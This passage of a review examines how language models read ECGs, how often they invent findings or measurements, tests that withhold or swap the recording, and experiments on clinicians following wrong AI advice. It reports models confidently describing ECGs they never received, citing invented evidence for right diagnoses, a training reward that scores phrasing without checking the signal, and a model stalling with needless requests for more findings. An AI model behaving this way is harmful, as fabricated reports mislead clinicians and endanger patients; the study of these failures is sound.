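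The ECG-LLM supplement covers some of these gaps with yes-or-no questions, usually 60 per finding. The model answered 97% of the questions about pacemaker rhythm correctly, and 93% of those about brief runs of ventricular tachycardia. For a long QT interval, it scored 88% under one label and 73% under another, "QTc prolongation". Recognising a pacemaker rhythm is easier than diagnosing a heart attack in a patient who has one, because paced beats distort the ST segment and the clinician needs special criteria. None of these large tests reports results for these patients separately.

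The models also do badly on poor recordings. ECG-LLM answered only 66% of general questions about noise in PTB-XL tracings correctly, when guessing would get 50%. ECG-GPT found 72% of the Yale ECGs with reversed leads, but only a third of its warnings about them were right. The Yale team had also restricted its data to ECGs with a continuous recording in all 12 leads, which may have removed the kind of tracing a paramedic gets when a patient is shivering or an electrode has come loose.

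The ECG-GPT paper proposes that clinicians upload phone photographs, but it gives no separate results for them. Liu and colleagues tested PULSE on photographs of 150 printed ECGs. Its accuracy in choosing among eight options fell by one to four points. On the Chinese dataset, where it had to identify every abnormality, its F1 fell from 59.0 to 47.8 out of 100. Liu and colleagues call the overall decline modest. That is fair for the multiple-choice questions, but losing a fifth of the score on the task closest to writing a report is serious.

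### Which findings benefit from specialised training

Specialised training helps most with atrial fibrillation and other rhythm disturbances. On 4,396 PTB-XL ECGs, LuminaECG found 92% of atrial fibrillation cases, while the general-purpose models found at most 16%. It also found 70% of left bundle branch blocks, compared with at most 6% for the general-purpose models. Across eleven findings that the paper calls critical, including ST elevation and a long QTc, LuminaECG still missed almost half. It found 50.8%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.6% for GPT-5.4.

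The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. In the paper's main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on word overlap, and ECG-R1, itself a specialised model, found only 1.1% of critical findings. Scores this low suggest that some models' answers did not fit the evaluation's long Chinese report format.

Soubh and colleagues ran a smaller test and had developed none of the models in it. With a short prompt, PULSE's results on the 70 Göttingen ECGs correspond to finding six of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation, with three false alarms. No general-purpose model found more than one case. PULSE was also better at detecting extra beats. A second specialised model, ECG-Instruct-Llama-3.2, had an overall balanced accuracy of 56.5%, below ChatGPT-5's 61.8%, so training on ECGs does not guarantee an advantage.

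However, for three findings that change treatment (wide QRS complexes, a long QTc and ischaemic ST changes), the best general-purpose models had higher balanced accuracy than either specialised model, whichever prompt the specialised models received. Soubh and colleagues found that most of these differences were not statistically significant. The study included only 14 patients with ST changes and 22 with a long QTc, too few to establish which kind of model reads these two findings better.

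## Invented findings and how they are tested for

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the causes of false statements. The model may have misread a faint wave, or it may have written the sentence without using the recording at all. A nurse or family doctor can check only some kinds of false statement against the ECG printout, and a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

### Three failures under one name

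The word "hallucination" covers at least three failures. The most obvious is reporting a finding that is not in the recording. Non-specialists can catch a gross example, such as "irregular rhythm" on a page of evenly spaced beats. But they are less likely to catch an invented subtle finding, such as small P waves or a millimetre of ST elevation, because those are the findings they needed help with.

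A model can also report a measurement it never made. For example, a language model can write "PR interval 160 ms" without measuring the tracing, because 160 ms is a typical value. Non-specialists have a better chance of catching this error than other invented findings, because they can count squares on the grid or check the machine's printed values. In *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, a general practitioner chose the correct range for a measurement from five options 93% to 95% of the time. Three models did so 22% to 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, only one general practitioner took part, and the ECGs were clear textbook cases.

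A correct conclusion supported by false reasons is the hardest failure to detect. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited "deep QS complexes" that were not in the recording. These are QRS complexes that point entirely downward, and they are a real sign of infarction. A doctor who later learned that the diagnosis was right would have reason to trust the model's next explanation more.

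### Why models invent findings

A decoder tends to choose probable words, so it can produce a familiar phrase even when little in the image supports it. *HalluScope* (2026) notes that researchers commonly attribute invented findings to this tendency and to statistical biases in the training data. The clearest figures come from chest X-rays. In *HalluCXR* (2026), models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity (29.6%) and fluid around the lungs (28.2%), and most often missed rare ones, including 75% of fractures and 71% of collapsed lungs.

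The explanations used in training make invented findings more likely. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* points out that in many ECG datasets, a language model wrote the explanations from the diagnosis and the machine's report, without access to the ECG signal. A model trained on them can learn that "left bundle branch block" goes with "notched R waves in the lateral leads", and write both whether or not the patient's R waves are notched.

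Another likely cause is that the image encoder loses detail. The two physicians in the benchmark read the intervals well from the same kind of image that the models received, so the images contained enough detail. This doesn't establish whether the encoder lost that detail or the decoder failed to use it.

Models may also take their answers from text. Lee and colleagues suggested that chatbots might read annotations on the page instead of the waves, and cropped their images to prevent this. A paramedic's photo of a printout would usually include the ECG machine's interpretation, and a model that copied it would appear to offer a second opinion. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, describe a widely used set of ECG questions whose background notes can mention extra beats or a pacemaker, which a model could then report without using the signal.

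Finally, training rewards complete answers. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest that because models learn to produce the expected answer, they may take shortcuts that ignore the image. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when the team told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. The model apparently behaves differently when it treats the image as present. The team did not examine the model's internals, so this remains a hypothesis.

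### Leaving out the recording

The simplest test is to ask the model about an ECG without attaching one. The only safe response is to say that the ECG is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about images that were not attached, covering 20 medical and non-medical subjects. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

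In 200 trials, the team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose an ECG that it had not received. STEMI was among the most common diagnoses. STEMI is rare among patients who have ECGs, but it is probably common in textbooks and published cases, which may be why the model diagnosed it so often. If an upload failed in an ambulance, the crew could receive a detailed report of a heart attack and have no reason to suspect that the model had not received the tracing.

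An application can prevent some of these cases by blocking questions that have no file attached, but it would also need to detect blank pages and unreadable signals. Selivanov and colleagues found that without an ECG, ECG-LLM responded with a request for the missing trace instead of a diagnosis. When they gave it random noise, it still produced a report, but the text no longer made clinical sense. They reported these observations qualitatively, without rates. Incoherent text is easy to notice, although a refusal would be better.

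A model that writes nonsense when given noise could still misread real ECGs. Han and colleagues found that disturbing the ECG input made one of their models perform substantially worse. This shows that the model uses the signal in some way, but not that it recognises a P wave.

### Substituting another patient's ECG

A stricter test replaces the patient's ECG with someone else's. The model still receives a plausible recording, so it can't pass just by detecting that the ECG is missing. If its answers remain equally accurate for the original patient, they did not depend on anything specific to that patient's ECG.

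*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* applied both tests to three models. Each case began with a yes-or-no question about one of 17 diagnoses. For every finding that the diagnosis required, the model then had to choose the relevant criterion, state whether the finding was present, locate or measure it, and decide whether the evidence was now sufficient. The table gives the results on PTB-XL recordings.

| Model | Measure | Correct ECG | No ECG | Another patient's ECG |
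|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | Opening diagnosis correct | 85.9% | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| | Average steps passed, of 4 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| GEM | Opening diagnosis correct | 84.4% | 55.4% | 54.9% |
| | Average steps passed, of 4 | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Opening diagnosis correct | 63.7% | 55.1% | 55.5% |
| | Average steps passed, of 4 | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

The two specialised models use the ECG for their opening diagnosis, because their accuracy falls to about chance without it. Yet they get almost as far through the four steps with no ECG or the wrong one. This is partly expected, because choosing a criterion takes only textbook knowledge and the next step is a yes-or-no question. But the correct ECG adds only 0.28 of a step for ECG-R1. On a smaller sample from the same collection, the two physicians passed an average of 3.5 and 3.7 of the four steps. The models seem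 to form an overall impression from the recording and fill in much of the supporting detail from general knowledge.

In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) used the same method for a different task. They gave four open models the history, vital signs and laboratory results from emergency department visits and asked whether each patient would need intensive care. They kept the text the same but provided either the patient's own ECG, an ECG from a patient with a different outcome, or no ECG. A model counted as benefiting from the ECG only if it made fewer errors with the patient's own recording than in either of the other conditions.

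None of the four met that standard on the intensive care task. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 52.3% with the correct ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none. MedGemma did better with an ECG than without, but it made no difference whose ECG it was, so comparing only its results with and without images would have wrongly suggested that it was reading them. On a second task, predicting whether a patient would deteriorate, both Qwen models scored somewhat higher with the correct ECG. Both tasks concern outcomes, which an ECG may not predict well once the vital signs are known, so the results don't measure how well the models interpret the tracing.

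Liang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer the right answer more strongly when it had the right patient's ECG. Its balanced accuracy for intensive care rose to 70.6% with the correct ECG, compared with 54.1% with the wrong one. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that scored 74.7% with or without the correct ECG, so a hospital choosing by accuracy alone would pick the model that ignores the ECG.

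### Misleading text and altered intervals

An evaluator could test whether a model follows a misleading history instead of the tracing by pairing a normal ECG with a story of crushing chest pain, or an ECG showing a blocked artery with a routine check-up, and counting how often the reported findings follow the story. *Hearsay* (2026) gives grounds for concern because it found that when three leading models received no image, the patient's demographic details influenced which diagnosis they invented. The models had to fill in a diagnosis field as well as write prose. In the comparison where demographics had the largest effect, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with prose acknowledging that the image was missing. A reviewer who read only the prose would pass those answers, even though software could copy the invented diagnosis from the field into a patient's record.

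A more precise test changes one feature of a recording. An engineer could lengthen the QT interval by 80 ms, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the reported value rises to match. *ExECG* (2026), a toolkit for explaining ECG networks, altered one recording so that a network's estimated probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.05% to 77%, but it warns that such edits can also introduce odd wave shapes unrelated to atrial fibrillation. A cardiologist should therefore inspect the altered tracings before anyone scores a model on them. There appear to be no published error rates from altered-interval or misleading-history tests of models that write ECG reports.

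### Checking each claim

Swapping recordings can show that a model ignores the ECG, but finding out which sentences are false requires checking individual claims. Xu and colleagues' signal checker confirmed every finding in only about 15% to 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations. Two models built to read signals, OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med, reached 25% to 30% on questions about rhythm and wave shape, but most other results were below 10%. The checker's own errors can't explain rates this low, since it fully confirmed 67% of clinical notes.

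When at least half of an explanation's findings had to be confirmed, the rates rose to between 70% and 80%. Many explanations therefore mix true and false findings. A family doctor who accepts a whole explanation after confirming its easiest statement would often be misled.

Human review is slower but reasonably consistent. The emergency physician and cardiologist in Lee and colleagues' study independently gave the same rating to 35 of 40 explanations from GPT-4o and 34 of 37 from Gemini. But they rated each explanation as a whole, so their results don't give the number of invented findings per report.

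### ECG-R1

ECG-R1, released in February 2026, is the most thorough published attempt to train a model not to invent findings. Jin and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images, and added an encoder for the raw signal. They then changed the training text, the way the model handles missing inputs and the behaviour that training rewards.

For the training text, software first measured features of each beat in each lead, including the PR interval, QRS duration, ST segment and QTc. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus then used these measurements and a protocol from an ECG textbook to write 30,000 interpretations of MIMIC-IV-ECG recordings. The protocol covers rhythm, conduction, enlarged chambers, ischaemia, and finally electrolytes and the QT interval. The team compared training on this text with training on an earlier set of explanations for the same ECGs, using the same model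 and settings. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 74.3% with the earlier explanations to 79.3% with the new text, and the score for citing actual ECG features rose from 66 to 80 out of 100.

To prepare the model for missing inputs, the team removed either the image or the signal from half of the training examples. This lowered accuracy slightly when both were present, from 82.0% to 80.3%. With only the signal, accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 36.8% for a version trained without the removals. The paper also proves a limit on how badly the model can do:

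Worst-case loss ≤ average training loss / α

Here α is the probability of the rarest input pattern in training. With the paper's settings, α is 0.05, so the worst case could still be 20 times the average. The measured results are therefore much better evidence than the proof, but neither covers the case where both inputs are missing. When the outside benchmark withheld the ECG entirely, ECG-R1 was right on 50% of the opening yes-or-no questions. This suggests that it kept answering, because refusals would normally have lowered the score.

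The final stage of training used a reward with three parts:

Total reward = format + diagnostic accuracy + evidence

The evidence part is the share of expected phrases that appear in each step of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek extracted up to three of these phrases per step from the reference text. This part rewards wording without checking the ECG signal and does not penalise additions, so a step that contains all three expected phrases and five invented findings still gets full marks. The accuracy part does penalise extra diagnoses. If the reference lists two diagnoses and the model gives both plus an invented infarct, it scores 2/3.

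Adding the evidence reward raised diagnostic accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, from 79.96% to 80.29%. Its largest relative effect was on the score for valid evidence from specific leads, which rose from 4.72 to 5.81. DeepSeek had both selected the rewarded phrases and assigned this score. With GLM-5 as the grader, the final ECG-R1 model scored lower than GEM on the same measure (4.66 versus 4.87).

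Four cardiologists provided a more independent check by rating the reports' factual accuracy on a five-point scale, where 4 means "mostly accurate" and 3 means "some errors". ECG-R1 averaged 4.34, GEM 3.89 and GPT-5.1 2.83. This is good evidence of improvement, but a hospital can't tell from an average how many of the 100 reports contained a dangerous invention.

ECG-R1's results on the benchmark are much less favourable. It got the opening diagnosis right in 86% of PTB-XL cases but completed the whole chain of reasoning in only 6%. On the smaller sample that physicians also read, it completed the chain in 8% of cases, compared with 56% for the general practitioner and 71% for an internal medicine specialist. It chose the correct range for a measurement 30% of the time, although its training text was built around measurements.

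The benchmark put ECG-R1 at a disadvantage by supplying only images, although the model can also read signals, and by using an unfamiliar question format. But a clinician with a paper ECG would also supply only an image and might well ask follow-up questions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the model is still weak on QT and QTc values and needs more training on rare conditions. The reward stage drew on the 500 most frequent report texts, so it provided little training on the unusual ECGs that non-specialists are least likely to recognise.

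### A classifier, a heat map and a guide

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and gives it more information. Vuong, Bui and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs*. A task-specific network first estimates the probability of five broad categories: normal, conduction disturbance, enlarged or thickened chambers, infarction, and ST or T wave changes. A method called Grad-CAM then makes a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the network's three most likely categories. Gemini receives the ECG, the heat map, the probabilities and a guide that other language models condensed from ECG textbooks.

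Adding the guide raised the average BERTScore from 0.818 to 0.953. Two language models acting as judges preferred the reports written with the guide in 62% and 76% of comparisons. The paper says the guide reduces unsupported claims, but it gives no count of them. A textbook guide would probably make wording more standard, which alone could raise BERTScore. The scores also cover only the short summary, not the fields that list findings and the evidence for each, where an invented wave would be most likely to appear.

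The heat map is a weak basis for a report. Vuong and colleagues instruct Gemini to treat it as the primary evidence, ahead of the ECG itself, but the network behind it detected only 44% of infarctions in a reported test, or about 60 of 136. When the network misses an infarct, the map may draw attention to the wrong part of the page. The map also shows where the network found something relevant, but not what it found, so a bright ST segment could be raised, depressed or normal. The system maps three of five categories, so at least two of its maps are for disease categories even when the ECG is normal. The comparison kept the heat map in both versions, so it doesn't show whether the map helps.

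### Where the remedies fail

Tying text to measured intervals helps only if the measurements are right. The wave-finding software in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* performed almost perfectly on QRS complexes in a separate test, but about 6% of the P waves it marked were false. If such software marks P waves in a patient with atrial fibrillation, a model that accurately reports its output will state a PR interval and may describe the rhythm as normal. Such errors also caused 63% of the failed confirmations when Xu and colleagues ran their checker on clinical notes. A report should therefore show where the software placed its markers, so that a family doctor can at least see whether a marked P wave sits on a flat line.

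Software can also run the same question through a model with and without the image and reject answers that don't change. Asadi and colleagues report that a system using this and other cross-checks stopped cardiac models from describing missing images, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. This is a strong remedy for failed uploads, but it won't catch a model that misreads a real ECG, because that answer does depend on the image.

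The remaining option is to abstain. *CARE-ECG* (2026) includes a verifier that triggers a fallback when the evidence for an answer is weak. Abstaining prevents some false statements, but it leaves the clinician with an unread ECG. Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 ECGs, and declining to read 30 of them avoids 15 of those errors, leaving 5 errors in the 70 it reads. If an emergency resident reads the other 30 with the 56% accuracy found in pooled studies, about 13 will be wrong, for a total of about 18, hardly better than the original 20. If a cardiologist reads them with 75% accuracy, the total falls to about 12 or 13. The ECGs that a model declines are probably harder than average, so both totals could be higher.

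A model can also abstain when it shouldn't. In the benchmark, ECG-R1 was given all the correct findings for a case and had to choose whether they established the diagnosis, with the options "yes", "no" and "further findings are required". It answered correctly about 23% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers, because it often chose the third option. When the only options were yes and no, it answered correctly about 90% of the time. For a paramedic with a patient in the ambulance, an unnecessary request for more findings could delay treatment as much as a missed diagnosis.

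## Experiments with non-specialist readers

Accuracy tests assess only the text a model produces, but the patient's treatment depends on what the clinician does after reading it. A clinician may catch a bad interpretation, ignore a good one or give up a correct judgement because the software gave a different answer. The last is an example of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Researchers measure this bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

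### Wrong labels on real tracings

The most detailed ECG experiment of this kind took place at University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues recruited 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, such as haematology and gastroenterology. All of them worked shifts in the emergency department, so the second group closely resembles the non-specialists who would use a language model. Each fellow read the same 100 paper ECGs three times, four weeks apart. Half of the fellows read them first with no suggested diagnosis and then with a single suggestion, and the other half did these two rounds in the opposite order. The researchers made the single suggestion wrong for half of the ECGs. In the last round, the fellows chose from four suggestions, one of which was correct.

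| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct suggestion | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Agreed with a wrong suggestion | 30.7% | 42.3% |

The two groups read ECGs equally well when given a correct suggestion, which removed the disadvantage of not being a cardiologist. The non-cardiology fellows were more easily misled by a wrong suggestion, although a difference of this size could be due to chance with only 15 people in each group.

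*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 9,000 readings and reported that wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the others. These figures probably compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. In Novotny and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct reading were 1.4 times as high with no suggestion, and 10.9 times as high with a correct suggestion, as with a wrong one. By those ratios, a fellow who is right 60% of the time alone would be right about 52% of the time with wrong advice and 92% with correct advice. Average accuracy rose in the single-suggestion round even though half of the suggestions were wrong, so a program that is right only half the time can raise a group's average accuracy while making its readings worse on the ECGs the program gets wrong.

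Wrong advice can also change the treatment clinicians recommend without changing how they read the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 internal and emergency medicine residents a short case and an ECG. Each resident drew a handout from a concealed stack, and some handouts carried a false computer interpretation of acute ischaemia. The false label made no significant difference to how residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended reopening or bypassing a coronary artery, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among residents who had themselves decided that the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those who saw the label recommended this treatment, compared with 25% of those who did not. The label seems to have made them surer of a conclusion they had already reached. The study used only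 one ECG, so the size of the effect may differ for others. An experiment that scores only clinicians' readings could miss this effect.

Both experiments built on a smaller one by Tsai and colleagues (2003), *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*. In it, 30 residents read 23 ECGs, and according to Novotny and colleagues, incorrect computer diagnoses significantly influenced the residents. All these experiments used the short labels that ECG machines print, so none tested an otherwise correct paragraph that leaves out a long QTc.

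### Trust grows when advice is usually right

The Brno fellows saw enough bad suggestions to have good reason to become wary. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

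| Radiologists | Rated correctly with correct suggestions | Rated correctly with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are much larger than the Brno model implies for wrong advice compared with no advice. Part of the difference arises because the mammography study compared wrong suggestions with correct ones. The run of correct answers at the start probably also contributed. If so, an experiment with planted errors in half of its cases will underestimate how far clinicians follow a tool that is wrong one time in twenty.

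*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in routine practice as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have become less careful about checking it, and the rejection rate alone cannot show which.

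### Experiments with language models

No published randomised experiment appears to have had non-specialists read ECGs with a free-text interpretation, whether correct or deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent, assured prose misleads people more than a printed label does, though this is plausible. The nearest evidence comes from ECG experiments that included no prose and from experiments that used prose in other tasks.

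*Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that involved only cardiologists. Six of them, from residents to senior physicians, looked for heart muscle disease in 403 ECGs, reading each one first without and then with a neural network's output. Sensitivity rose by 10.9 percentage points and specificity by 5.6, though some of that gain could come from looking at each ECG twice. About 65% of the patients had the disease, a far higher share than any family doctor would see. The reported averages also do not show what happened when the network was wrong.

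The trial closest in design to the missing ECG experiment is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In mid-2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

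This is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among physicians who read the bad advice. So 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, though the trial can't show whether the training reduced it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so it is also unknown whether flawed advice was worse than none.

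Physicians can also fail to use good advice. Goh and colleagues randomised 50 family, internal medicine and emergency physicians to work with or without a language model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A family doctor who ignored an accurate ECG report would likewise benefit little from it.

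*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found that physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI help. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of 120 consultations without AI and 75% of 140 with it. The adjusted gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model wrong. These physicians were answering questions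 in their own field, so a nurse reading an ECG would probably be worse at telling good advice from bad.

### A worked example of team accuracy

The figures in this example are invented. Readers working alone interpret about 60% of ECGs correctly, and a model interprets about 65% correctly. Readers who use the model's advice are right 80% of the time when the advice is correct and 35% of the time when it is wrong.

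Accuracy with the model = 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 35% = 64%

For 2,000 ECGs, the numbers are as follows.

| | ECGs | Right without the model | Right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 1,300 | 780 | 1,040 |
| Model wrong | 700 | 420 | 245 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 1,285 (64%) |

The last row alone would make the model look like a modest success. The other rows show 260 more correct readings where the model was right and 175 fewer where it was wrong. If the errors the model causes are, on average, more than about one and a half times as harmful as those it prevents, patients are worse off despite the higher accuracy. This could easily happen if the model mostly helps with axis deviations and misleads readers about blocked arteries.

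Copying the model's answer every time would give the correct reading for 1,300 ECGs, 15 more than the readers get right with its help. The readers still matter because they correct 245 of the 700 cases that the model gets wrong, but they also overrule it in 260 cases where it is right. With these reading accuracies, the model has to be correct in at least 56% of cases for readers to do as well with it as without it. That threshold depends on the population, so a model that helps on a cardiology ward could do net harm in a clinic where page layouts are unfamiliar to the model or recordings are poor.

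The example also assumes that readers alone do equally well whether or not the model errs. In practice, readers and the model probably misread many of the same difficult tracings. Suppose readers alone were right in only 45% of the cases that the model gets wrong, and in 68% of the rest. The totals would stay the same, but wrong advice would lower readers' accuracy by 10 percentage points instead of 25. Researchers therefore need to know readers' unaided accuracy on the ECGs that the model misreads to find out how much its errors lower accuracy.

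### What makes oversight work

Skill helps, but years of experience are an imperfect measure of it. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of machine reports and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, but those with more than 36 years changed only 28.4%. These figures measure willingness to edit rather than skill at finding errors, because they don't include whether the unchanged reports were correct.

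Most of these experiments gave participants plenty of time. The Brno fellows had no time limit, and the Pakistani physicians had more than 12 minutes per case. An emergency doctor who is interrupted every few minutes has less opportunity to question a plausible sentence, so the published results may overstate how well doctors would oversee the AI during a shift.

The reader also needs the tracing to check the report. The Brno fellows had good paper copies, but a language model's report can reach a phone or a patient's record without the ECG attached, and then the user can only judge whether the prose sounds right. Even with the tracing, some statements are much easier to check than others. If a report says "QTc 510 ms by Bazett's formula, measured in lead II" and marks the start and end of the interval, a nurse can measure it, but checking "No ischaemic changes" takes skill the nurse lacks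 in judging the ST segments and T waves in all 12 leads.

#### Reading before seeing the output

Clinicians who record their own reading before seeing the AI's have a judgement to defend, and the record shows any change of mind. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared this order with using the AI during diagnosis and found that accuracy improved substantially either way. This is weak support for insisting on one order, particularly as only five junior specialists answered first. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but when the model was wrong, they abandoned about a third of their initially correct answers. For a paramedic who cannot interpret the ST segment, a compulsory first reading may be little more than a guess. Its main value may be to show the hospital how often the software changes decisions,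 and in which direction.

#### Highlighted evidence

In Chanda and colleagues' study, sources and highlighting, which are meant to help users check an answer, also made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, the difference is large enough to make displayed evidence a separate safety question.

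ECG reports can easily contain such misleading support. Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026), in *RAG-TRACE*, gave language models diagnostic criteria from a library to use in writing reports on 1,083 German ECGs. With keyword search, 46.8% of the reports from GPT-4.1-mini gained criteria that the patient's measurements contradicted or could not test. The library may account for much of this, since 33 of its 47 entries had no numerical rule to check. But an emergency resident who saw a textbook criterion beside the diagnosis could reasonably assume that the patient met it.

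Heat maps have similar problems. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) discusses a study by Arends and colleagues that tested 12 ways of highlighting what an ECG network relied on and found limited reliability. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), radiographers trained to report X-rays disagreed with an AI's heat maps in 45.8% of cases. Non-specialists may lack the expertise to disagree. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments and improved their diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. For ECGs, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that clinicians mostly take highlighting as reassurance and seldom change management because of it,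 but such reassurance helps only when the interpretation is correct.

#### Displayed uncertainty

In *SPICED-ACS* (2019), Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested the effect of displaying a certainty index for the machine's diagnosis of a heart attack. Readers interpreted ECGs more accurately when they saw an index, but high certainty was associated with worse readings and low certainty with a trend towards better ones. Knoery and colleagues suggest that doubt makes people put more effort into reading the tracing, though they did not measure reading time. If they are right, a confidence figure from a chatbot could do harm, because Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence about blocked arteries was as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

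People may also disregard the AI's confidence figure. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' average trust score was 6.95 when the AI's confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low.

Offering several diagnoses is another way to express uncertainty, and in the Brno study it worked better than a single suggestion of unknown quality. Converted as before, the odds ratio for four options implies about 83% accuracy for a fellow who is right 60% of the time unaided. But the fellows had already seen each ECG twice, and choosing from a list is easier than writing a diagnosis. The correct answer was also always among the four options, and a language model that listed three wrong diagnoses would give none of this benefit.

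#### A cardiologist to call

A colleague who can read the ECG is the most dependable safeguard, but only if the user asks for help. In the Swedish primary care centres, cardiologists corrected every false diagnosis that family doctors brought to them, but the family doctors seldom asked. Doctors cannot rely on feeling unsure as a cue to ask. Among the non-cardiology fellows in Brno, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.15 when the suggestion was wrong, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

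Instead of relying on clinicians to call when they feel doubt, a fixed rule could require a call whenever their first reading differs from the model's text. In the worked example, only the model is right on 26% of ECGs and only the reader is right on 21%, so they would disagree on at least 47%. No cardiology service could take that many calls. Both are wrong on another 14%, and if they make the same mistake, the rule doesn't trigger a call. A more practical rule would require a call only when the disagreement concerns a finding that changes treatment, such as a blocked artery, a long QTc before a risky prescription or new atrial fibrillation, though it would still miss shared mistakes.

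### Whether a clinician in the loop is enough

The argument for relying on the clinician is that a report is only advice, and the clinician, who has the patient, the history and the tracing, can reject it. The experiments give this some support. Non-cardiology fellows in Brno accepted correct suggestions twice as often as wrong ones, and in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, 37 of 46 physicians improved with the model and one got worse. American device law also gives weight to a professional's ability to independently review the basis for a recommendation.

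Those results depend on readers who know enough to recognise a bad suggestion. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, most of the NHS clinicians interviewed did not trust machine readings, and several had learned in training to ignore them. One said of a printout that reported a STEMI, "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI". A clinician who distrusts the machine still has to decide whether it is wrong or the finding is too subtle for them to see, and only someone who reads ECGs well can do that. The Swedish family doctors often accepted the machine's false diagnoses. A user who cannot verify the text can sign it and be held responsible for it, but provides little protection against its errors.

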